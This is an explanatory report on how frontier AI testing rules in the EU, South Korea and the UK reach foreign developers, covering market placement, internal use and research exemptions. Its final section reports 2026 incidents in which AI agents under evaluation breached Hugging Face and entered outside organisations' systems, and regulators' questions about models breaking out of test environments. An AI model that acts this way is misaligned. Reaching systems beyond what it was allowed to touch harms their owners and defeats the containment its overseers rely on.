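# How frontier AI testing rules reach foreign developers, and why some models are withheld from some countries

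## What connects a developer to a government's AI testing rules?

AI testing rules are laws that require developers to test their AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, manage the risks they find, and document or report the results. They apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26.

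The duties look similar from place to place. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for frontier AI up to June 2026, including six US state bills and the EU's code for developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the model's risks. The frameworks differ more on whether an outsider must check the work. Legislators in California and New York removed that duty from their bills before passing them, while Illinois kept it.

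South Korea's law contains a typical testing duty. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems pass a computing threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit their findings to the Ministry of Science and ICT (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*). The ministry has set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

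Few of the companies that train such models are based in South Korea or the EU. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the world's most advanced models. California is unusual in regulating local companies, since several leading laboratories have offices there. Most other governments that want frontier models tested must write rules for foreign developers, which can often choose whether to offer a model there.

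### Making a rule and enforcing it

In law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people and conduct. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) defines extraterritorial jurisdiction as a state's competence to make, apply and enforce rules for persons, property or events beyond its territory. Legislatures make the rules and courts apply them. Enforcement covers physical and coercive acts such as searching an office, seizing a server or collecting a fine.

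A state can pass laws about conduct abroad much more freely than it can enforce them there. South Korea's National Assembly can pass a law that binds a laboratory in Montreal, but Korean inspectors cannot enter that laboratory unless Canada agrees. A developer can therefore owe a legal duty to a government that cannot directly compel it to comply. Much of the practical reach of AI testing rules depends on the staff, customers and revenue the developer has in that government's territory.

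International law recognises several grounds on which a state may make rules. The law firm Lehman, Lee & Xu lists the main three as territory, nationality, and substantial effects within the state. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that these grounds overlap, so several states may claim authority over the same conduct, and that customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims. Unless the governments agree otherwise, a developer must meet every testing duty that applies to it, even if another government already regulates the same model.

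### Four possible links

A testing rule has to specify what ties a developer to the territory. The simplest link is location. A government can regulate a company that has its headquarters or computers in the country, and the company can avoid the rule only by moving. This link is of little use to a government with no frontier laboratories at home.

A government can instead look at where the developer supplies the model, as the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) explains that the Act's duties fall on a provider that places such a model on the EU market, paid or free, even if the provider is based elsewhere. The link is territorial in form because the supply takes place inside the EU, but the rule changes what people do where the testing happens, usually in a laboratory on another continent.

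A third possible connection is use of the service. Mainland China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public there, and the US state laws apply based on activity in the state. The EU also has such a link, but for AI systems, which are the finished products that companies build on models. Freshfields notes that the Act covers a foreign provider of a system if people use the system's output in the EU.

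The broadest link is effect, which covers a developer whose conduct elsewhere has consequences in the territory, even if it has supplied nothing to anyone there.

Developers control some of these facts more than others. A company decides where it sells, but it has only partial control over where people use its service and hardly any over where the effects occur. Staying out of a market can therefore free a developer from a rule that depends on supply, while a rule that depends on effects may still apply. If testing rules do drive companies to withhold models, this should happen first where withholding removes the duty.

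### South Korea's effects clause

South Korea's AI law, which came into force on 22 January 2026, shows how an effects link works on paper. It is called both the "AI Basic Act" and the "AI Framework Act" in English. The first name is more literal, while the second follows Korean translation guidelines, according to a note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

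Article 4(1) extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects South Korea's domestic market or users in South Korea. Cooley, the Future of Privacy Forum and the legal publisher Chambers all describe the clause in roughly those terms. The Forum also infers that the Act may cover a company that affects the Korean market only "indirectly", for example through AI-driven analytics, with no product on sale in the country. That would make the clause wider than the EU's market test, but Cooley and Chambers do not use the word "indirectly" in their descriptions. None of the three mentions the "substantial" effect that international lawyers require for this ground of jurisdiction, so the ministry has a good deal of discretion in applying the clause. The ministry does not seem eager to apply it broadly, since the US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry stresses a "minimum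 regulation" approach.

Article 36 requires a foreign AI business with no address in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds. According to the International Trade Administration, these are total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in Korea over three months. A company that has paid a fine for ignoring one of the ministry's orders may also need a representative. Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe use of AI* describes the 10 billion won threshold as domestic sales. The difference matters because almost any commercial frontier developer earns that much worldwide. Kabar reported that OpenAI and Google met the criteria. OpenAI has said it will comply, according to Digital Today.

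The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own, as Chambers notes. This gives the ministry someone in Korea to question and, if necessary, fine.

The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine under the Act at 30 million won (about $21,000), which is 0.003% of the revenue at which a developer must appoint a representative. According to the Forum, the ministry can fine a developer for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or disobeying a corrective order. A developer that skips its risk assessment would therefore face a fine only if it refused a ministry order to comply. The government also planned a one-year grace period. The Act has perhaps the widest reach of any AI law in force, but its penalties are among the lightest,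 so a large company has little financial reason to leave Korea because of it.

### The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the best-known testing bodies, but no law obliges developers to give it anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in its report of 18 November 2026 that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee noted that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see a new model before release. In practice, developers do cooperate. The government said in a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with leading developers and the US government.

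Ministers have defended the absence of a law by arguing that the country might lose its access if it passed one. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. He worried that Britain would lose the models if it regulated. According to the same article, officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

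Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His own committee had described the leading developers as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. Both statements can be true. Parliament could, like the EU, bind any developer that sells in its market, but it could not send inspectors to San Francisco to enforce the rules, and the developer could stop selling in Britain. Reynolds and Byrne disagree mostly about how likely developers are to do that.

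The government may gain a narrower power through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which it tabled an amendment in October. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On Smith's reading, the bill could reach a developer because other companies depend on its model. If an energy company or a data centre uses the model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the clause and reads it broadly, whereas the Cabinet Office had described the more modest aim of exploring stronger protections and ways to report incidents. A power to require tests would also be hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said in December. The bill had not become law by the end of November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules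 raise communications challenges* (2026) gave 7 December as the date of its return to the House of Lords.

### One model, three routes

Tamarack, a hypothetical company, has all its staff and computers in Montreal. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, enough to cross both the EU and Korean thresholds. Canada can regulate Tamarack because the company is based there, regardless of how it releases the model. Any other government needs some other link to Tamarack before its rules can apply.

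Suppose that Tamarack first opens a chat website. When it offers accounts to people in Lyon, it supplies the model for use in the EU. A subscriber in Albany gives it some activity in New York State, and one in Busan gives it a user in Korea. If the site is open to people in Shenzhen, Tamarack is offering a service to the public in mainland China. One website can quickly create all these links, but it also leaves Tamarack with the most control. The company can cut the links one territory at a time by blocking visitors based on the location of their internet connection, their phone number or their payment card, although some people will get around the block.

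Next, Tamarack sells access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Tamarack is now the upstream actor, and the customers who build the products are the downstream actors. A customer in Munich creates a supply link with the EU, much as the website did. A customer in Brazil that sells a tutoring app to schools in Seoul is a harder case, because Tamarack has no contract with anyone in Korea, yet its model is answering Korean pupils. An effects clause could still cover Tamarack, and the Korean Act places duties on companies that develop AI as well as on those that build services with it. If the schools were in Lisbon, the question under EU law would be whether the Brazilian firm had brought only its app to the EU market or Tamarack's model as well. Tamarack can forbid its customers to serve a given territory, but it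 has to rely on them to obey.

Finally, Tamarack publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, for anyone to download. A single upload makes the model available in every country at once. The EU's supply link can arise even though Tamarack charges nothing. In mainland China, Tamarack runs no service, so the duties of a service provider fall on any Chinese company that downloads the weights and opens a chatbot to the public. In Korea and the US states, Tamarack could argue that the activity and effects come from other people's use of the model and are not its own. It would probably also escape the duty to appoint a Korean representative if it sold nothing and had no users to count. The Commons committee describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Tamarack cannot undo the release, and blocking by location does not work on a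 file that thousands of people already hold.

### Five outcomes for users abroad

Tamarack may respond to a foreign rule in several ways, and news reports often call all of them a "ban" or a "block". In a full release, users in the territory get the same model with the same features on the same day as users at home. In a delay, they get it later. A delay looks like a permanent refusal until it ends, so any count of withheld models depends on when it is made.

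Tamarack may also release the model without a feature, such as voice or memory. It would still have to meet any testing duty that attaches to the model, because the model is on the market. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that testing rules were the cause. Privacy or competition law is a more likely cause, because either can apply to the feature itself.

Developers who release downloadable weights usually withhold a model from a territory by excluding that territory in the licence. People there can still obtain the files, but they have no permission to use them. That matters a great deal to a bank's lawyers but very little to a hobbyist.

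Trusted access means releasing a model only to organisations the developer has selected. The best-known case is Mythos, which Anthropic released this way in April 2026 after the model had shown that it could find software vulnerabilities by itself. The developer selects organisations rather than countries, but a whole country can still be left without access if none of its organisations are selected.

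In all of these except full release, the developer holds back something it could have offered. People can also lose access because of an order from the developer's own government. CSIS records that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. People abroad lost access even though Anthropic had not decided to withhold the models from them.

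## When is a model made abroad placed on the EU market?

The EU bases its testing duties on whether a model is supplied in the EU, so the AI Act's reach depends on what counts as placing a model on the market and which company is considered to have placed it there.

The duties apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training exceeded that figure.

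GPAI models with systemic risk are the Act's strictest tier, which starts at 10^25 operations. Only providers of these models have the testing duties in Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. Their remaining duties, according to an online FAQ by the European Commission, are to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its hardware against theft.

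### The legal test

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place GPAI models on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or elsewhere, according to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service. A San Francisco company with no staff or servers in Europe can therefore be covered. A Paris laboratory that sold its model only in Canada would fall outside the clause.

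Article 3(3) defines the provider as a person or body that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a retailer pays a contractor to train a model and then releases it under the retailer's brand, the provider is the retailer, not the contractor. For finished AI systems, the Act also regulates importers, distributors and deployers (the organisations that use a system in their work), but the European Commission notes that the Act's rules for models cover only the provider. An employer in Lyon that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on sale in the EU therefore does not have to check whether the model complies.

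Under Article 3(9), a model is placed on the market when it is first made available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies among the possible means of supply.

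The requirement of a commercial activity excludes some releases, but the Act does not define "commercial activity". The European Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, for the general meaning of market placement, and wants each case assessed on its facts. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives some idea of its thinking. It explains that the Commission disregarded several small research models when setting its computation threshold, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them and they did not represent the models the Act should cover. A university that posts a research model may therefore fall outside the rules, and the Act separately exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services would find it hard to argue that the release was non-commercial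 or that the model was developed solely for research.

Only the first supply in the EU counts, so a model's launch date elsewhere does not affect when the duties begin. A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that launched a model in the United States in June 2025 but did not bring it to the EU until October would not get this transition period, while a competitor that launched in both markets in June would. The European Commission also treats all the versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as a single model. Its FAQ acknowledges that a release today may therefore still benefit from the transition period, even if the developer markets it as a new model.

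### Routes to the market

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the only authority that can enforce the rules for GPAI models, and it has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that follows a different interpretation may be right, but it should expect to defend that interpretation in court.

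In paragraph 53, the European Commission gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. In some, the customer receives the model itself, through a software library, a download from a public repository, a physical copy or an installation on the customer's own computers. In others, the model stays on the provider's machines and the customer uses it through an API or a cloud service. The remaining examples are a chatbot on a website, a mobile app in an app store, and internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

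Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and offers that system on the market, the model also counts as being on the market, and the company owes the duties for both. This applies even if the company only runs a chatbot and the weights never leave its servers, so it cannot avoid the model duties by arguing that it supplies only a service.

In its guidelines, the Commission assumes in every example of supply that the model is available "on the Union market", but it does not explain whether a website that merely fails to block European visitors meets that condition. A developer that wants to stay off the EU market would be wise to block those visitors and exclude the EU in its terms of service.

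### A model inside another company's product

Many models reach users through products that other companies build. If the maker first supplies the model to a company on the EU market, the maker is the provider of the model. The company that builds a product with it may be the provider of an AI system, which has separate duties.

The case is harder when the maker hands its model to a downstream company outside the EU, because the maker itself has then supplied nothing in the EU. The European Commission still considers the model to be on the EU market once the downstream company sells its finished system or puts it into service there. The Commission's stated aim is that all general-purpose AI models used in the Union should comply with the Act. The maker is normally the provider.

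This means that Tamarack, the hypothetical Montreal developer, owes the duties for its model if its Brazilian customer sells the tutoring app to schools in Lisbon. The sale brings Tamarack's model to the EU market along with the app.

Tamarack can avoid this result if it has excluded the distribution and use of its model on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for that market. If the Brazilian company sells the app in Lisbon anyway, it becomes the provider of the model.

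The Commission cites Article 3(10) of the Act in support of the exclusion, and that part of its reasoning is fairly strong. A maker can be said to supply a model for use in the EU if it sets no restrictions, but not if it forbids use there. It is harder to see why the downstream company should become the provider. Article 3(3) requires a provider to develop the model or have it developed, and to market it under its own name. The Brazilian company has done neither if it only bought access to Tamarack's model and sold an app. A court might accept the Commission's reading because the alternative would leave a model in use in the EU with no provider, but the treatment of the downstream company is the part of the guidelines most open to challenge.

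The Commission also does not specify what form an exclusion must take. A licence clause that forbids any use or distribution in the EU should be enough, but a remark in a press release that the model is "not yet available in Europe" probably would not be, since it describes the developer's plans without forbidding anything. The guidelines do not require the developer to monitor its customers, but it is unclear whether a developer that knowingly tolerated European sales could still rely on its clause.

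### Who owes the testing duties in four cases

In each of these hypothetical cases, the model took more than 10^25 operations to train and entered the EU after August 2025.

If an American company sells API access to a bank in Lille, the American company is the provider and has the testing duties, wherever its servers are. If the bank builds an assistant for its customers, it may have duties for that system, but it does not have to test the underlying model. Only if the bank retrained the model heavily would it have testing duties, which would apply to its modified version. The Commission's rough criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the bank would have to use more than 10^25. If it did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25,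 or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission expects that few companies currently exceed the limit.

When a Chinese company uploads its weights to a public repository free of charge, as DeepSeek has done, that company is the provider, not the firm that hosts the repository. If a start-up in Valencia downloads the weights and launches a chatbot built on them, the Chinese company still has the testing duties. This holds even if the licence is open, because the Act's exceptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

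Another American company supplies its model only to an electronics manufacturer in Osaka, which builds it into a household robot and sells the robot in Germany. The contract contains no restriction on Europe. From the first German sale, the American company is the provider and owes the testing duties, although it has no customer in the EU and may not know about the sale. This matters only to developers that have stayed out of the EU or kept a particular model out, because a developer that already sells the same model to Europeans owes the duties anyway.

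If the licence clearly bars the manufacturer from using the model in anything sold in the EU, and the manufacturer sells the robot in Germany anyway, it breaches the licence. Under the Commission's reading, it also becomes the provider of the model in place of the developer. It must then meet the testing duties itself, which would be difficult. It can run evaluations on the model, but it does not have the training records, and if it uses an API it cannot secure the data centre where the weights are stored. A careful manufacturer would either not sell the robot in Germany or use a different model, so in practice the exclusion probably keeps the model out of the EU.

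### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with regulators on its behalf. Article 54(1) requires the provider to do this by written mandate before it places the model on the market, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the mandate must allow the AI Office and national authorities to contact the representative about any compliance question, in addition to the provider or instead of it, and must allow the representative to give them the documents they need.

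South Korea requires a representative only from companies above certain levels of revenue or use. The EU has no such minimum, so a start-up in Toronto with ten paying customers in Europe needs one. The EU's exception is for providers that release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so every non-EU provider that has testing duties must have a representative.

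The European Commission also interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies with more than a certain number of users to obtain a separate licence. The Commission expects the licence to let people use the model for any purpose, with narrow exceptions for safety, and it does not accept access checks that unfairly discriminate by country of origin. A licence that bars use in the EU would almost certainly fail this standard. If regulators found the exclusion unclear, a small developer that relied on such a licence would be a provider in the EU and could not use the open-source exception.

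When a customer takes the model to Europe, the maker may struggle to appoint a representative in time. The American company in the robot example would have had to appoint one before the first German sale, but it does not control when that sale happens. To be safe, a maker can either write the exclusion into its contracts from the beginning or appoint a representative in advance.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that sells representative services, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

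### The wider rule for AI systems

Article 2(1)(c) sets a different rule for AI systems and does not mention GPAI models. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. For example, a recruitment agency in Mumbai might use an AI system to rank job applicants for an employer in Vienna and send back only a list of names. The agency has sold no software in Austria, but the employer uses the system's output there, so the Act covers the agency as a deployer.

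The testing duties of the company that made the model inside the agency's software depend on whether it or someone else has placed the model on the EU market, not on that list. The two rules can overlap, since the Commission treats some internal uses of a model as market placement, but different facts trigger them.

If legislators had extended the output rule to models, developers would often still have had to test models they withheld from the EU.

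### Can a condition of sale govern conduct abroad?

A developer usually tests its model in its own country, before anyone in Europe can use it. Scholars have debated, in the context of copyright, whether the EU can regulate such earlier conduct by setting conditions for entering its market. Article 53(1)(c) requires every GPAI provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting opt-outs, the notices by which rights holders refuse to let others copy their works for data mining. Recital 106 adds that this duty should apply wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by training its model under laxer rules.

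The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais objects, in the Wolters Kluwer blog post *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, that recital 106 stretches the copyright duty beyond the text of Article 53. He points out that recitals explain a law and cannot create duties. He also argues that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where copying happens determines whether it was lawful. If a company copied books on servers in Texas and later sold the finished model in Europe, it did not infringe EU copyright. He thinks it would be odd to punish that company for breaking EU copyright rules when it had obeyed all the copyright rules that applied to it. He accepts that EU law applies if part of the copying has a clear connection with the EU, as some web scraping does.

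The main reply is that the duty is a condition of market entry. Quintais attributes this argument to Abbamonte, who derives the condition from Article 2(1)(a), and finds essentially the same argument in Stieper and Denger. On this view, the EU can decide which models companies may sell in Europe, much as it does with other products, without changing Texan copyright law. Rosati defends the duty by arguing that the copying is essential to training and so is part of a process that ends with the model's release in the EU. Quintais answers that both EU copyright law and the AI Act treat training and release as separate acts. Peukert takes a middle position and would apply the duty if the provider had scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU.

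Most of the objection does not apply to testing. The testing duties are in Article 55, which is part of the Act's binding text rather than a recital, and they do not depend on another body of law that stops at the EU's borders. A provider that skips its evaluations breaches the AI Act itself, and Quintais's argument allows that a provider can breach the Act without infringing copyright. Testing is also closer to ordinary product regulation, because an evaluation examines the model that Europeans will use. A copyright policy concerns how the developer obtained its data, which need not affect the model's safety.

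Article 55 still regulates conduct abroad quite directly, because it covers more than the finished model. Providers must consider risks that arise from development, and the Commission counts the large pre-training run as the beginning of the model's life. Providers must also secure the physical infrastructure, which may be a data centre in Arizona. Under the market-entry argument, these duties are justified because the provider chose to sell in Europe and could have stayed away.

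That justification is weakest for the American company whose Japanese customer sold robots in Germany, because the American company never decided to enter the EU. But it could have forbidden European use in its contract. Without that option, the Commission would be imposing duties that the company had no way to decline, and Quintais's objection would be much stronger.

Quintais preferred a voluntary solution, and he saw one in the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of measures providers can use to show that they meet their duties. A provider that signed would in effect agree to offer in the EU only models that had complied with EU copyright law throughout their development. The same approach works for testing, because a company that has signed up to a duty has little ground to object that the EU imposed it from abroad.

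### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus did not change the territorial test in Article 2(1), although it replaced or added other paragraphs of Article 2, on certain regulated products and on personal data. It also kept the definitions of provider, placing on the market and making available, along with the duties in Articles 53 to 55. It delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028, but gave GPAI providers no such delay.

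Two amendments do affect foreign developers, though only slightly. The AI Office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. An American company that offers a model and a chatbot built on it will therefore usually answer to one regulator for both. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal act that would have given the code general validity across the EU. A foreign provider can still refuse to sign the Code and use another way to show that it complies.

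Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, probably misdates the Commission's original guidelines rather than reporting a revision. It gives two dates for them, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, and the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines regularly, and it could change its rule on excluding the EU without amending the Act.

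## Does EU law cover tests and internal use before a model is released?

Developers usually test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before they launch it, and most of them do so outside the EU. At that stage nobody in Europe can use the model, so in the ordinary sense it is not on the EU market. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. AI researchers also commonly assume that a developer's best current model is one it has not released. If EU law applies only from launch, the AI Office has no authority over a model while its developer is still learning what it can do.

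### The research and testing exemptions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the model on the market or, for an AI system, puts it into service. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the work must still comply with any other EU law that applies to it, and the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

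That phrase has a narrow meaning. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, on HealthManagement.org, describes it as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify that a system conforms to the rules. A hospital trial of a diagnostic tool would fit this description, but an AI developer's own check on whether its model can write malware probably would not.

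In practice, Article 2(8) affects when a developer answers to the AI Office more than whether it runs tests. Suppose a US laboratory evaluates a model in March and launches it in the EU in June. The exemption covers the March evaluation, but by June the laboratory must have assessed the model's risks, which it can hardly do without the earlier tests. If it cancels the launch, the AI Office probably has no right to see the results.

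The European Commission's guidelines rely on recital 114 to extend risk assessment back to the large pre-training run. The Commission also wants providers to estimate, before that run starts, how much computation they will need. If the estimate passes 10^25 operations, providers have two weeks to notify the Commission, possibly many months before launch.

These demands are compatible with Article 2(8) if they apply only to a developer that later releases the model in the EU, because only such a developer becomes a provider. If a court found a conflict over risk assessment, Article 2(8) would prevail over the recital. That rule would not resolve a conflict over notification, because the two-week deadline is in Article 52(1) itself. Legislators evidently intended the Act to cover some activity before launch.

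The exemption in Article 2(6) has no end date but covers far fewer models. It applies to AI that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, research aimed at a product is exempt only until the product is on the market or in service, and any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. A laboratory could not rely on Article 2(6) for a general assistant that both its scientists and its lawyers use.

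The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, research is scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. It is product-oriented if it is done to develop a product or scale up its production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw is scientific, while finding ways to use training chips more efficiently is product-oriented.

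Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose seems the better criterion, since Article 2(6) mentions purpose and not scale. But purpose is hard to apply as a criterion in a company where a basic finding may improve next year's model.

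Researchers can also lose the protection by publishing their work. They routinely post models and code alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that this may make them liable under the Act. Many university groups could still argue that they were not engaged in a commercial activity.

### When internal use counts as market placement

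The European Commission gives nine examples of placing a model on the market, and internal use is the only one in which the model has no customer. Internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service the developer supplies to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to screen every request that Europeans send to its chatbot, or to rank applicants for jobs in its Madrid office.

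The example comes from recital 97, which exempts purely internal use if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission in effect reads this to mean that the duties apply to all other internal use, but that does not follow from the recital. Article 3(10) still requires a supply for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff has arguably not supplied it to anyone.

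Pistillo sets out two ways around this problem. One is for a court to read "commercial activity" to include use in the provider's own business, as another EU regulation does. He doubts this reading will succeed, because it would erase most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service. Article 2(1)(a) mentions both for AI systems but only market placement for models.

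He finds the other route more persuasive. Under Recital 97, a model counts as on the market when its provider sells a system built on it or merely puts that system into service. Laboratories usually have to give a model tools and permissions before it is much use to their staff, which turns it into a system. Most internal use of powerful models would then fall under the Act.

The weakness is that the recital would give models a trigger that legislators left out of the article. Pistillo replies that without that trigger the Act could cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models while leaving out those built on the most capable ones. This is a good reason to amend the Act, but a court might hesitate to fill the gap itself. California's legislators avoided the difficulty by naming internal use in their statute. Andrš (2026) takes a similar view to Pistillo's in *You Don't Have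 to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

### A model used only inside a US laboratory

A laboratory in San Francisco might train a model with more than 10^25 operations and give access only to its researchers there. If it has no European office and does not use the model for anything it sells in Europe, the EU testing duties almost certainly do not apply to it. Even on Pistillo's reading, the duties would apply only if the laboratory put a system into service, and Article 3(11) defines this, for a company's own use, as use "in the Union".

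If the laboratory gave its engineers in Dublin access, it would be using the system in the EU, and on Pistillo's reading it would have to meet the duties for the model. The laboratory could easily avoid those duties by ending the Dublin office's access. A broad interpretation of internal use might therefore lead developers to withhold models from their own European staff.

The laboratory might instead keep the model in San Francisco but use it to run a service that Europeans buy. The Commission's example describes this situation, provided that the service has customers in the EU. The guidelines do not state that condition clearly, because "in the Union" comes at the end of the sentence and may refer only to the people whose rights are affected. But the Act requires a link to the Union market, which would not exist without European customers.

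The law is least clear when the laboratory uses the model to help train a successor that it will sell in Europe. The older model may be essential to making the product even though no customer uses it, and the guidelines do not address this case. If EU law covers such work, its testing duties would apply to much of the automated research inside leading laboratories. Article 2(6) would exempt little of it, because improving the next commercial model is product-oriented.

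### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The Code of Practice is clearer about the period before launch, at least for models that a developer intends to release in the EU. Pistillo quotes its measures, which bind only the companies that sign. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before it goes on the market. They also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training would therefore have to reduce the risk or stop development, not just postpone the launch.

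Signatories also write a report on each model, describing how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report outlines how they plan to develop the model further over the next six months. They must examine the model's ability to automate AI research, because the Code lists that ability as a source of systemic risk.

### The incidents of summer 2026

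On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a security breach. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had caused the breach during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic then reported that one of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Google announced a similar case in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but press accounts of the Commission's inquiry mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

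The Commission could not yet enforce the rules when the OpenAI incident happened. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes that the duties had applied since the previous year, but the powers to investigate and fine began only in August. The duties do cover risks of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

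OpenAI had told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required the incident to be reported, but that future incidents may not have to be.

The Commission did not name the companies that received its first information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In a speech on 9 October, she said that one topic of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

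Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiry. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient.

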